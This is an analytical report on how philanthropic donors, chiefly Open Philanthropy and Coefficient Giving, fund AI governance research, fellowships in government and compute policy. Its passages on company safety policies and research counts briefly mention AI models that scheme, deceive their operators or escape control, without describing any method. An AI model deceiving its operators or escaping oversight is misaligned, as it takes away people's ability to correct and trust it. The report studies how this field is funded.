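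The choice of years makes the largest difference. The next table compares the main donor for AI with the main channel for global health, except in 2019, when both figures are Open Philanthropy's own.

| Year | AI | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $110 million | More than $327 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $397 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $418 million |
| 2026, expected | More than $1 billion | Close to or above $1 billion |

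The 2024 figure for global health is what GiveWell says it directed that year. Robinson's claim holds comfortably for 2019 and 2024, but not for 2025. That year, Coefficient Giving gave $351 million to AI and the other funders on Manifund's list gave about $157 million. The total of about $508 million is within the range for global health. AI will probably receive more than global health in 2026, even though Coefficient Giving has raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, because the other AI funders also expect to give hundreds of millions of dollars.

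So Jacobin is right about the direction of change and Robinson about most of the movement's history. Neither figure measures spending on AI policy.

Jacobin also argues that the movement is ignoring its own criteria, because AI can hardly be neglected when investors have poured money into companies such as Anthropic. This confuses two kinds of spending, since money that buys chips and trains products does not necessarily pay anyone to study how governments should regulate them. But philanthropy has made the field less neglected. In 2024, when the funder's lower estimate put the field at $200 million or less, an extra $1 million would have added at least 0.5 per cent. It would add about 0.05 per cent to the $1.85 billion that Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. By the movement's own reasoning, a new donor should now want stronger evidence that the next grant will achieve something.

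### Institutes with one main donor

Epoch AI publishes a list of the donations of $70,000 or more that it receives. Since June 2022, Coefficient Giving has given about $47.8 million of the roughly $50.1 million for which the list states an amount, or 96 per cent. The largest gift from anyone else was $600,000, from Tallinn.

Epoch AI's list of donations includes a gift of $22.7 million in October 2026. This is almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient Giving has promised over three years, so Epoch AI has probably not yet received most of the money. The length of the grant gives Epoch AI some protection, because its staff don't have to worry about renewal every few months. But Epoch AI is using the money to roughly triple its capacity, and if the grant ended, no other donor on the list has ever given enough to pay the larger staff.

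Besides receiving donations, Epoch AI does paid work for companies and governments, and its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a British government department. The list omits the value of these contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of total income is lower than 96 per cent. The contracts make Epoch AI somewhat less dependent on a philanthropist but more dependent on the companies whose technology it measures.

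The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions for public policy, including about existential risk, probably gets most of its income from the same donor. Open Philanthropy first recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's projects, an average of $2.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records $10.08 million over another three years, awarded in February 2025, an average of $3.4 million a year. The institute's entire revenue in 2024 was $3.1 million, according to Grantable, a website that compiles American tax filings. The newer yearly average exceeds that revenue, and the older one was about two-thirds of it. These shares are approximate, because charities may record a multi-year grant as income in a single year.

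Some organisations have a wider range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a technical safety organisation. CSET, the Georgetown institute, started with Open Philanthropy's money, so the list is less varied than it looks. BlueDot had raised $71 million by September 2026, and its $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving was a little over a third of that.

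Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. If an institute will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. The limit protects the institute only if other donors exist. If Epoch AI had applied this limit to the donations on its list, the $2.2 million from other donors would have let it raise about $4.4 million in total, less than a tenth of what it received.

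Having a range of donors is especially useful in policy work, where a donor's identity affects how officials hear an argument. A European institute benefits from European donors, and a conservative one from conservative donors. Donors' identities matter less for a technical laboratory.

### Money for other AI concerns, and from companies and governments

People who work on discrimination, surveillance and workers' rights raise money from a wider group of foundations, but in much smaller amounts. *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the European AI & Society Fund secured €10 million in pledges after 18 months of fundraising, an average of about €560,000 per partner. Since 2020, the fund has awarded €13.6 million to public interest groups in 27 countries. Coefficient Giving committed roughly twenty times as much to AI in August 2026 alone.

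That comparison exaggerates the difference in policy funding, since much of Coefficient Giving's money pays for technical research. The European fund is also only one source of money, and foundations such as Hewlett, one of its partners, make their own AI grants. In its *Strategy 2026-2030*, the fund says it wants more money and more varied funders, free from corporate ties. Even so, someone starting a career in AI policy will find far more money for work on catastrophic risk than this fund can offer for work on civil rights.

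Larger foundations outside the movement do fund AI work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced more than $75 million in AI grants for 2025, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs*. Recipients included a project that uses AI to advise farmers and another that forecasts medical needs in emergencies. These grants mostly help people use AI, so little of the money is available for research on how to regulate it.

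Company and government programmes mostly support technical research. NVIDIA has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. A fund of more than £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute, with contributors including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, supports research on making AI systems behave as intended. The US government's AI Forge programme offers university teams about $1.5 million each to study how AI systems work and how to control them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, manages a fund of just over $10 million that AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023. Its recent projects include tests of AI models' ability to help with cyberattacks, but it appears to be winding down.

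These programmes are only part of what companies and governments spend, since both also employ policy staff. But they suggest that a technical researcher who falls out with Coefficient Giving has more alternatives than a policy researcher. A policy institute may also refuse company money because it wants to advise on how to regulate the companies.

The Astralis Foundation is one of the few large newcomers with a strong interest in governance. It supports work on AI policy in Europe and international cooperation in Asia, and its grantees include the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. Astralis says that no single donor dominates its pool and that it accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. It gave more than $30 million to over 15 organisations in its first 18 months and hoped to reach about $100 million in 2026. But it doesn't accept unsolicited applications, so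 an institute looking for an alternative to Coefficient Giving has to wait for Astralis to approach it.

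## How funding shaped the questions researchers asked

A handful of donors pay for most research on AI governance, so their priorities probably affect what researchers study. Donors can bring new researchers into the field by paying for posts and training that would not otherwise exist, back people who already work on the subjects they care about, or change researchers' minds.

Suppose a foundation wants more work on AI treaties. A graduate who would have joined a law firm takes its fellowship instead, which adds a researcher to the field. The foundation also selects a professor who has written about treaties for years and pays for two assistants. A privacy law scholar switches to treaties because grants are available for that work, and after a few years believes, or finds it prudent to say, that treaties matter more than privacy. All of them publish papers on treaties, but only the privacy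 scholar's stated views have shifted towards the foundation's priorities.

In *Epistemics (Part 1)* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the movement's money buys prestige for subjects that scholars would otherwise take less seriously, pushes those subjects up research agendas, and skews published opinion towards what funders like. He adds that opinion can become skewed even if nobody changes their views to please funders, because funders seek out and reward work that resonates with them. Thorstad called his points sketches and offered no data, but the history of particular institutes provides some.

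### Three institutes

At GovAI, Open Philanthropy picked a scholar, Dafoe, whose interests matched its own, and its money then helped him employ others. Dafoe founded GovAI at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018 as the successor to earlier groups at Oxford and Yale. His research agenda of that year divided the subject into what AI will be able to do and how soon, how companies and governments will compete over it, and what institutions people would choose if they could cooperate. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have supplied these questions. In 2017, the year of his first grant, Dafoe was already telling an EA Global audience that the field needed work on AI races and on who should control a superintelligence.

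By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from EA Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy provided about four-fifths of that total, and the other two funders were also close to the effective altruism movement. Later funding was explicitly for recruitment as well as research. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building* (2025) records $441,613 for research and a "talent pipeline" of people who want to enter the field, in addition to a larger general grant the same month.

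GovAI left Oxford in 2021. It told the effective altruism community that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role and the university would not let him hold both posts. As a new non-profit outside Oxford, GovAI depended on donors, and fundraising was among its first tasks. It lists publications in *International Organization*, *Science* and the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which choose their own referees, so outsiders still check some of its work. But referees mostly judge whether an author has answered a question well, and have much less say over which questions an institute takes up.

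CSET, the Georgetown institute, mostly does research that a Pentagon official with no interest in extinction or the distant future could have commissioned. Its analysts count scientific papers, patents, job advertisements and investments, translate Chinese policy documents, and trace where the parts of a computer chip come from. The centre's $55 million founding grant allowed it to do this work on a large scale at a university, with data scientists and translators on the staff.

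Open Philanthropy's concerns influenced CSET mainly through the choice of staff and subject. The centre's first director, Jason Matheny, had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, long before Open Philanthropy existed, so the grant cannot have given him the idea. Many of the centre's analysts would probably have worked on China or defence technology anyway, but the grant moved them towards AI.

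The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy probably would not have formed without the effective altruism movement, which supplied the money and many of the people likely to apply for its jobs. It began as an AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that came out of the movement and received funding from Open Philanthropy. The team took its present name in 2023. Much of its early work concerned chips, including how smugglers might get them into China and how to verify a chip's location.

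### Computing power, from paper to law

All three institutes worked on the governance of computing power, or compute, so it is a good test of whether their funding changed policy. The best AI chips have few makers and few large buyers, and governments can count them, unlike ideas or data. Officials who know who has the chips therefore know roughly who can train a leading model, and they can deny chips to those who break the rules.

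Lawmakers can also define a threshold in terms of compute, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Most companies that use AI never come near it, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

The idea had several origins. In March 2018 Tim Hwang published a paper on how the supply of computing power affects who can use AI and who can control it. He ran an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT with money from other donors. Two months later Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Their result made compute look like a good measure of progress. OpenAI had taken a grant from Open Philanthropy, but its researchers also had a commercial and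 scientific interest in the subject.

Saif Khan and his colleagues at CSET then mapped the chip supply chain in detail. Their reports from 2020 and 2021 found that American, Dutch and Japanese firms controlled much of the machinery for making advanced chips, and recommended that the three countries jointly restrict exports of this machinery to China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and the Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls the following year.

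That sequence probably reflects some influence, but Washington had begun restricting China's access to chip technology for other reasons. In 2019 American officials pressed the Dutch government not to let China buy the most advanced chipmaking machine, and in 2020 they cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, also recommended coordinated controls in 2021, although Matheny was one of its members. Without CSET, the United States would very likely have restricted chips anyway, perhaps later and with less knowledge of which machines mattered.

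There is a stronger case that the funded groups influenced the compute thresholds in AI law. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, classified systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no threshold for training compute. Negotiators added one in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, because they needed a quick way to distinguish the most powerful general models from the rest. Researchers at GovAI and elsewhere had already been working on that problem. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

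In February 2024, Heim and others at GovAI, OpenAI and several universities set out the whole case for governing AI through compute in a longer paper. They also warned that badly designed rules could damage privacy and concentrate power. By then, researchers had moved on to enforcement, including those at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In May 2025 the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require exported AI chips to be able to report their location. Cotton would have worried about China without effective altruists, but the institute contributed by working out whether such a check was feasible.

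On this evidence, donors had the most effect where politicians wanted to act but lacked a method, and much less effect on whether politicians wanted to act. Some researchers in the field may not have chosen chip controls, which aim to keep China behind. Ding, for example, had warned the movement against treating AI as a race between two countries.

### What would have happened without the grants

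*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, explains why a grant's effect is hard to determine. If Alice gets a grant, its effect is the difference between her field with the grant and without it, rather than everything she discovers. If the money had gone to Bob, he might have done something better. If ten other teams were already working on Alice's problem, they might have found her results anyway.

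The movement has argued over what difference Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI made. Critics say that it helped the company succeed and so sped up AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant changed little beyond giving the funder a say in how the company treated safety. Both sides are guessing what would have happened without the grant. The defenders' argument is much weaker for policy institutes, which could not turn to venture capitalists. In 2017 a group that wanted to study who should control a superintelligence had perhaps two or three possible donors in the world.

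Research on AI policy would still have existed without Open Philanthropy. Defence ministries, companies and established think tanks all had reasons to pay for it, and foundations were already supporting work on fairness and accountability. But the field would have been smaller, and researchers would probably have written more about military uses, economic competition and discrimination, and less about loss of control. Government might have filled part of the gap, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that American federal agencies have had limited interest in research on making AI systems behave as intended, and there is little reason to think they were more interested in the politics of superintelligence.

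Campos and Schiff's chapter reviews existing work and contains no new data, so it cannot measure how funding shaped research questions. They put Open Philanthropy's grants in the field at $330 million by 2023 and think it "difficult to overstate" how much that money mattered. Their better argument is that funders in this field cannot measure their results directly. A charity that distributes malaria nets can count deaths, and an environmental group can measure carbon dioxide, but nobody can count extinctions that did not happen. Funders therefore rely on indirect signs of success, which they choose according to their views about where the danger lies. A donor who thinks compute is the key to safety will count a new paper on compute as progress, and if that view is mistaken, nothing in the following few years is likely to correct it.

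They also think the movement's origins narrowed its questions. Its founders treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem for gifted researchers, whereas campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented theirs as social problems from early on. Because a technical problem leaves the public with little to do, some of the most effective tactics of other movements, such as combining public pressure on a company with private talks with its staff, received little attention. Close ties to AI companies may also have made funders reluctant to pay for hostile campaigns. Campos and Schiff write that after ChatGPT, major funders quickly increased their grants for policy and some activists began to call publicly for a pause in AI development.

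### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Grants only partly explain why researchers at separate institutes ask similar questions. The researchers also share a culture, which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine how it works in web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

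The study opens with an imagined computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a student group, follows debates about it on online forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. No funder tells the student what to think, but the student first encounters AI as a question about the future of humanity and may never come across other questions, such as how much the people who label training data are paid.

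Forecasts narrow the choice further. Someone who expects transformative AI within ten years will see a treaty as urgent and slow labour law reform as largely irrelevant. Prizes influence research more directly because the sponsor sets the question. Thorstad mentions $1.5 million on offer for short arguments about AI risk. Even when a sponsor rewards an entrant who disagrees with it, as Open Philanthropy did in its own contest, the sponsor has still chosen the topic.

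Close personal ties among researchers help good ideas spread, but they also let bad ideas survive. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often share offices, homes and friends with one another and with employees of AI companies. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research group, told the publication that it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. Each decision like this is sensible, but their combined effect is to keep strangers out of the field.

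There are signs that outside checking is weak. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an external audit or an outside test of its main claim. This was a small pilot coded by one person, and the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28 per cent. The study did not code ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, and the ten papers were technical rather than political.

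Ahmed and colleagues' study has a similar limit. They chose to describe one community in depth and largely left out parallel ones, including AI ethics. Physicists and economists also have prizes, conferences and friends who hire one another, so the study cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. The notes to a podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, present the field as sustained by urgency of its own making and much of it as rooted in American hostility to China. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where she presented the work, she came to the subject from research on China's social credit system. That background may have helped her notice things insiders miss.

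The law professor Kevin Frazier saw a more varied group in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), with members from many countries and professions, including people who build AI and would lose from strict rules. He doubted that the community had achieved much by then, since a widely reported letter calling for a pause had not slowed anyone down. Frazier directed a centre on law and AI risk, so he was hardly a neutral judge of the community's openness. His definition was also loose enough to include people who merely shared some of its doubts, which was bound to make the group look diverse.

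### Did anyone change their mind?

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021, and 15 later ones on AI safety. It concludes that effective altruist organisations saw the lack of relevant academic expertise as the main problem. Karnofsky had decided that no academic field was the natural home of knowledge about advanced AI, so the funder set out to create one. The interviews therefore support the idea that the funder deliberately used its money to create researchers.

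One computer science student said he had resisted the movement's arguments about AI because they seemed to conflict with what he knew of machine learning. He changed his mind because of population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much the lives of future people should count. By his own account, he was persuaded by an argument rather than a grant, though he could have been flattering himself.

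A professor described the opposite pressure. He said that perhaps a better person would spend more time on AI safety, but that if he did, he would "stop getting funding" and could no longer support as many students. At that time, ordinary research funding drew people away from the subject. This professor plainly did not feel free to choose his topics, though critics of effective altruist funding sometimes write as if scholars would have that freedom without it.

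The incentive has since reversed in parts of computer science. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on the rush into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They joked about why academics had joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years. People in this field do seem to be changing topics because of money and demand, though that does not mean they have changed their opinions. Many of the newcomers were also students with no earlier field to leave.

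There is strong evidence that donors brought new researchers into the field and chose which ones to support, but little evidence that they changed what established researchers believe. Such evidence would likely be scarce even if the effect were real, because people rarely tell an interviewer that a grant changed their convictions.

### The argument about present harms

If donors create and select researchers for one set of problems, other problems may get less attention. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for showing that commercial face analysis worked worst on darker-skinned women, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broadest version of this criticism in 2024. They group effective altruism and longtermism with five other ideologies, including transhumanism and rationalism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace the group's ideas about intelligence to the early twentieth-century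 eugenics movement. They argue that the same vision of utopia or apocalypse leads some people to build superintelligent machines and others to warn against them, and that neither group pays much attention to people whom AI harms now.

The argument explains well why people who build AI and people who worry about its risks so often know each other. It is weaker as an objection to the research, because an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. A risk could be real even if eugenicists' intellectual descendants were the first to discuss it. The history also doesn't show that funding one kind of research reduced funding for another.

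Deborah Raji, who has audited commercial AI systems, has a more practical objection. She and Roel Dobbe studied real incidents involving AI and found that safety researchers' terms described many of them. But to understand why the systems failed, they also had to examine the organisations and people involved. On this view, research that starts from an imagined future system misses causes that are visible today, and would also be worse at preventing disasters.

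Some critics take long-term risks seriously. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) does, but objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention when existing models already need governing. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to give catastrophic risk some attention, but it doesn't establish how much, which is what the two sides mostly disagree about.

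### What the public thinks after reading about extinction

One form of the charge is easy to test. If warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms, people who have just read such warnings should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

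They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

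The warnings raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

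The second experiment fits the study's title less well. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that only just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few stray results were to be expected. Their conclusion that reading about extinction does not consistently distract people from immediate harms is fair.

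But the experiments tested members of the public a few minutes after they had read some headlines. The claim about funding concerns how foundations spend their budgets, how ministers spend their time and which thesis topics students choose. Money and time spent on one problem are unavailable for another, even if people can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

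### What researchers publish and what companies promise

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in the first year (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in the last (6.4 per cent), when they overtook ethics papers. Silva and Oduro argue that the field is defining whose suffering counts. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities.

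Some of that contrast follows from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro instructed the models to classify research on social bias as ethics unless its authors treated it mainly as a problem of advanced AI. They acknowledge this and add measures that don't depend on the label. For instance, only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Papers showing that filters for toxic language penalise speakers of African American English were classified as ethics, even though this is a flaw in a safety measure.

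By their figures, however, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, and the share of all papers that dealt with ethics rose from about 4.6 to 6 per cent. Ethics research might have grown faster if safety had not become fashionable, but the data cannot show whether it would have. The simplest crowding-out claim, that ethics research shrinks as safety research grows, is wrong for these conferences.

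In the same counts, ethics researchers published 183 papers on governance and law, while safety researchers published only 28 on policy, strategy and related subjects. The dangers that donors talk about most, which are scheming AI, biological weapons, dangerous abilities and control, accounted for another 28. Money from effective altruists therefore set the agenda of peer-reviewed AI research very incompletely, if at all. A more likely explanation for the small numbers is that the groups it funds publish elsewhere, in policy reports, on forums and in briefings for officials. These reach ministers sooner than conference papers do, usually without peer review.

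Crowding out is easier to see in company rules than in research. Most of the safety policies that leading AI companies have published take effect when a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could escape control. Few contain any trigger for discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. Barnes's team and other groups with effective altruist funding helped to design this kind of policy, so the priorities they were funded to pursue did influence company rules. In the policies' defence, when companies wrote them, many countries already had laws against discrimination, and almost none had a law on dangerous abilities in AI models.

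Present harms from AI have also lost attention for reasons unconnected with effective altruism, so longtermist donors are not responsible for all of the decline. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. American politicians have attacked research on diversity and race in general.

Most of the money Moskovitz and Tuna spent on AI would probably not have gone to civil rights groups otherwise. By the funder's own reasoning, it would have gone to work on pandemics, malaria or farm animals. People are scarcer than money, and a young lawyer who takes a well-paid fellowship on catastrophic risk is not available to sue a landlord over biased tenant screening. Thorstad is surely right that secure research posts attract some people who would have preferred another subject, though no study has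 counted them.

### Proposals to join the two fields

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have sometimes wanted the same thing and still failed to cooperate. In 2022, Gebru's institute set out to start a "Slow AI" movement. The next year, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in AI development, but Gebru and other ethics researchers criticised it severely because it focused on extinction. Campos and Schiff find it paradoxical that the safety movement has kept close ties with AI companies but largely failed to form a coalition with ethics researchers, who seem like more natural allies.

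Roytburg and Miller proposed in 2025 that AI ethics and AI safety share research programmes and conferences. Their proposal starts from problems that both fields already study under different names. Ethics researchers want automated decisions to be transparent to the people affected, while safety researchers want to interpret what happens inside a model. Questions about who is accountable for a system similarly overlap with safety research on how people can supervise a system more capable than they are. A tool that shows why a model rejected a loan application might also help to show whether it is deceiving its operators, and researchers could build it without first agreeing on the value of future generations.

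Such cooperation depends on very few people, and a few retirements or job changes could undo much of it. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a single camp rose from 83 to 91 per cent.

A joint conference costs little, but joint research needs a donor who will pay for work on both catastrophic risk and discrimination. Coefficient Giving's last open call for governance work excluded projects without major relevance to catastrophic risk, and the foundations that support work on discrimination have far less to spend. Researchers who want to study loan decisions and deception together can still describe the project to each funder in its preferred terms. That may get the work done, but both sets of donors will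 think the researchers share their priorities.

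## Fellows and advisers in government

Research on AI policy has little effect unless someone in government can understand it and act on it. Fewer than 1 per cent of AI PhD graduates go into government, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge. Since 2022, donors linked to effective altruism have tried to fill this gap, mainly by paying fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies and by funding RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government.

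### How the Horizon fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot saw the need for such a programme while recruiting for CSET in 2019. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls that many candidates knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, so it was less risky to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy agreed to run a trial fellowship until he had his own organisation.

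Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort, including grants to individual fellows and some of their hosts. Five of the 15 fellows went into government, at Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate subcommittee, the Pentagon, the federal cybersecurity agency and the health department. The remaining ten joined think tanks and other non-profits.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, Zwetsloot's new non-profit, then took over the programme. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million (39 per cent). Another 58 per cent came through three managers of donor-advised funds, accounts from which people recommend gifts to charity, so the tax filings don't show who gave the money. Some of it may also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, who use such funds for part of their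 giving. Horizon says it refuses money from anyone who appears to want the fellowship to produce particular policies.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the process for the 2027 cohort:

1. Applicants choose Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Horizon assesses them through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. They need to know their technology but don't need policy experience.
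2. From January to March, fellows train part-time and online in how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting specialists.
3. In April and May, fellows decide which hosts to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and nearly all of them find a place.
4. Fellows usually start in the summer. The host directs their work and Horizon pays them: $78,000 a year for junior fellows, who can only go to think tanks, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows.

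Junior placements last six months and the others a year, with the possibility of a second term. A congressional office gets a full-time specialist without paying a salary. Horizon reports that more than 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, so the programme's influence can outlast its funding. All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service, though people are likely to speak well of a programme that gave them a job.

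Horizon says that it doesn't select fellows for their ideology or teach them policy positions. Fellows have checked AI tools for fairness and helped to run the government's free Covid test and mask programme. But where Horizon advertises can also affect who applies. One notice, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, appeared on effective altruism's opportunities board under "global catastrophic risks".

### What the ethics rules allow

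The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits, universities and some other organisations lend their employees to federal agencies while still paying them. Agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office, as Senator Ted Cruz complained in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). This makes it hard for outsiders to know how many borrowed staff work on AI.

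Press reports often cite the same law for fellows in Congress, but each chamber also has its own ethics rules. Senate Ethics Committee guidance (2021) requires the supervising senator to decide whether a fellowship is mainly educational or mainly a way to get the office's work done. *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that the Senate bars fellows from working on matters in which the company or industry that pays for them has an interest. Their supervisors must also disclose who pays them and how much. The House rule is broader. According to POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, a fellow's duties should bring the sponsor no direct or indirect benefit, apart from what the fellow learns.

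These rules are easier to apply to a drug company that pays someone to work on a bill about drug prices than to Horizon, which sells nothing and says it takes no policy positions. If a sponsor's "interest" means only a commercial stake, Horizon's fellows can work on AI freely. If it includes what the sponsor's donors want the government to do, the fellows could do almost no AI work, and a climate foundation could not pay for a fellow who worked on climate. The rule is a weak safeguard because the senator who benefits from the free help is often the one who interprets it.

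### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. The three senators were leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer.

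Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal sat on the Judiciary Committee, which had recently unveiled plans to license AI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, both of which were helping to develop AI rules.

Critics objected to both the arrangement and the policies it might encourage. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funder, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He inaccurately described the foundation-funded fellows as the AI industry's staff, but his group makes the same objection to company-sponsored fellows. Deborah Raji,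 who audits AI systems, argued that licensing would entrench a few large companies. Others feared that the fellows would direct Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

Open Philanthropy replied that it was separate from Horizon. According to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said Horizon's founders had worked as consultants when they started the fellowship, until they could set up their own legal entity. He denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. Asked about fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees were quite critical of the industry.

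These replies are plausible about daily control. But in 2022 the fellowship carried Open Philanthropy's name and the foundation made grants directly to fellows, so it was closer to the first cohort than the word "separate" suggests. Even without instructing anyone, a donor will get more attention for its concerns if it pays for more people who know about AI to enter government and many of them already worry about the same risks.

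Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked. Its reporting is weaker evidence that they influenced legislation, because a senator who wants to regulate AI is also more likely to ask for an AI specialist. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation. But fellows have an advantage over lobbyists because they already work in the office and don't have to ask for a meeting.

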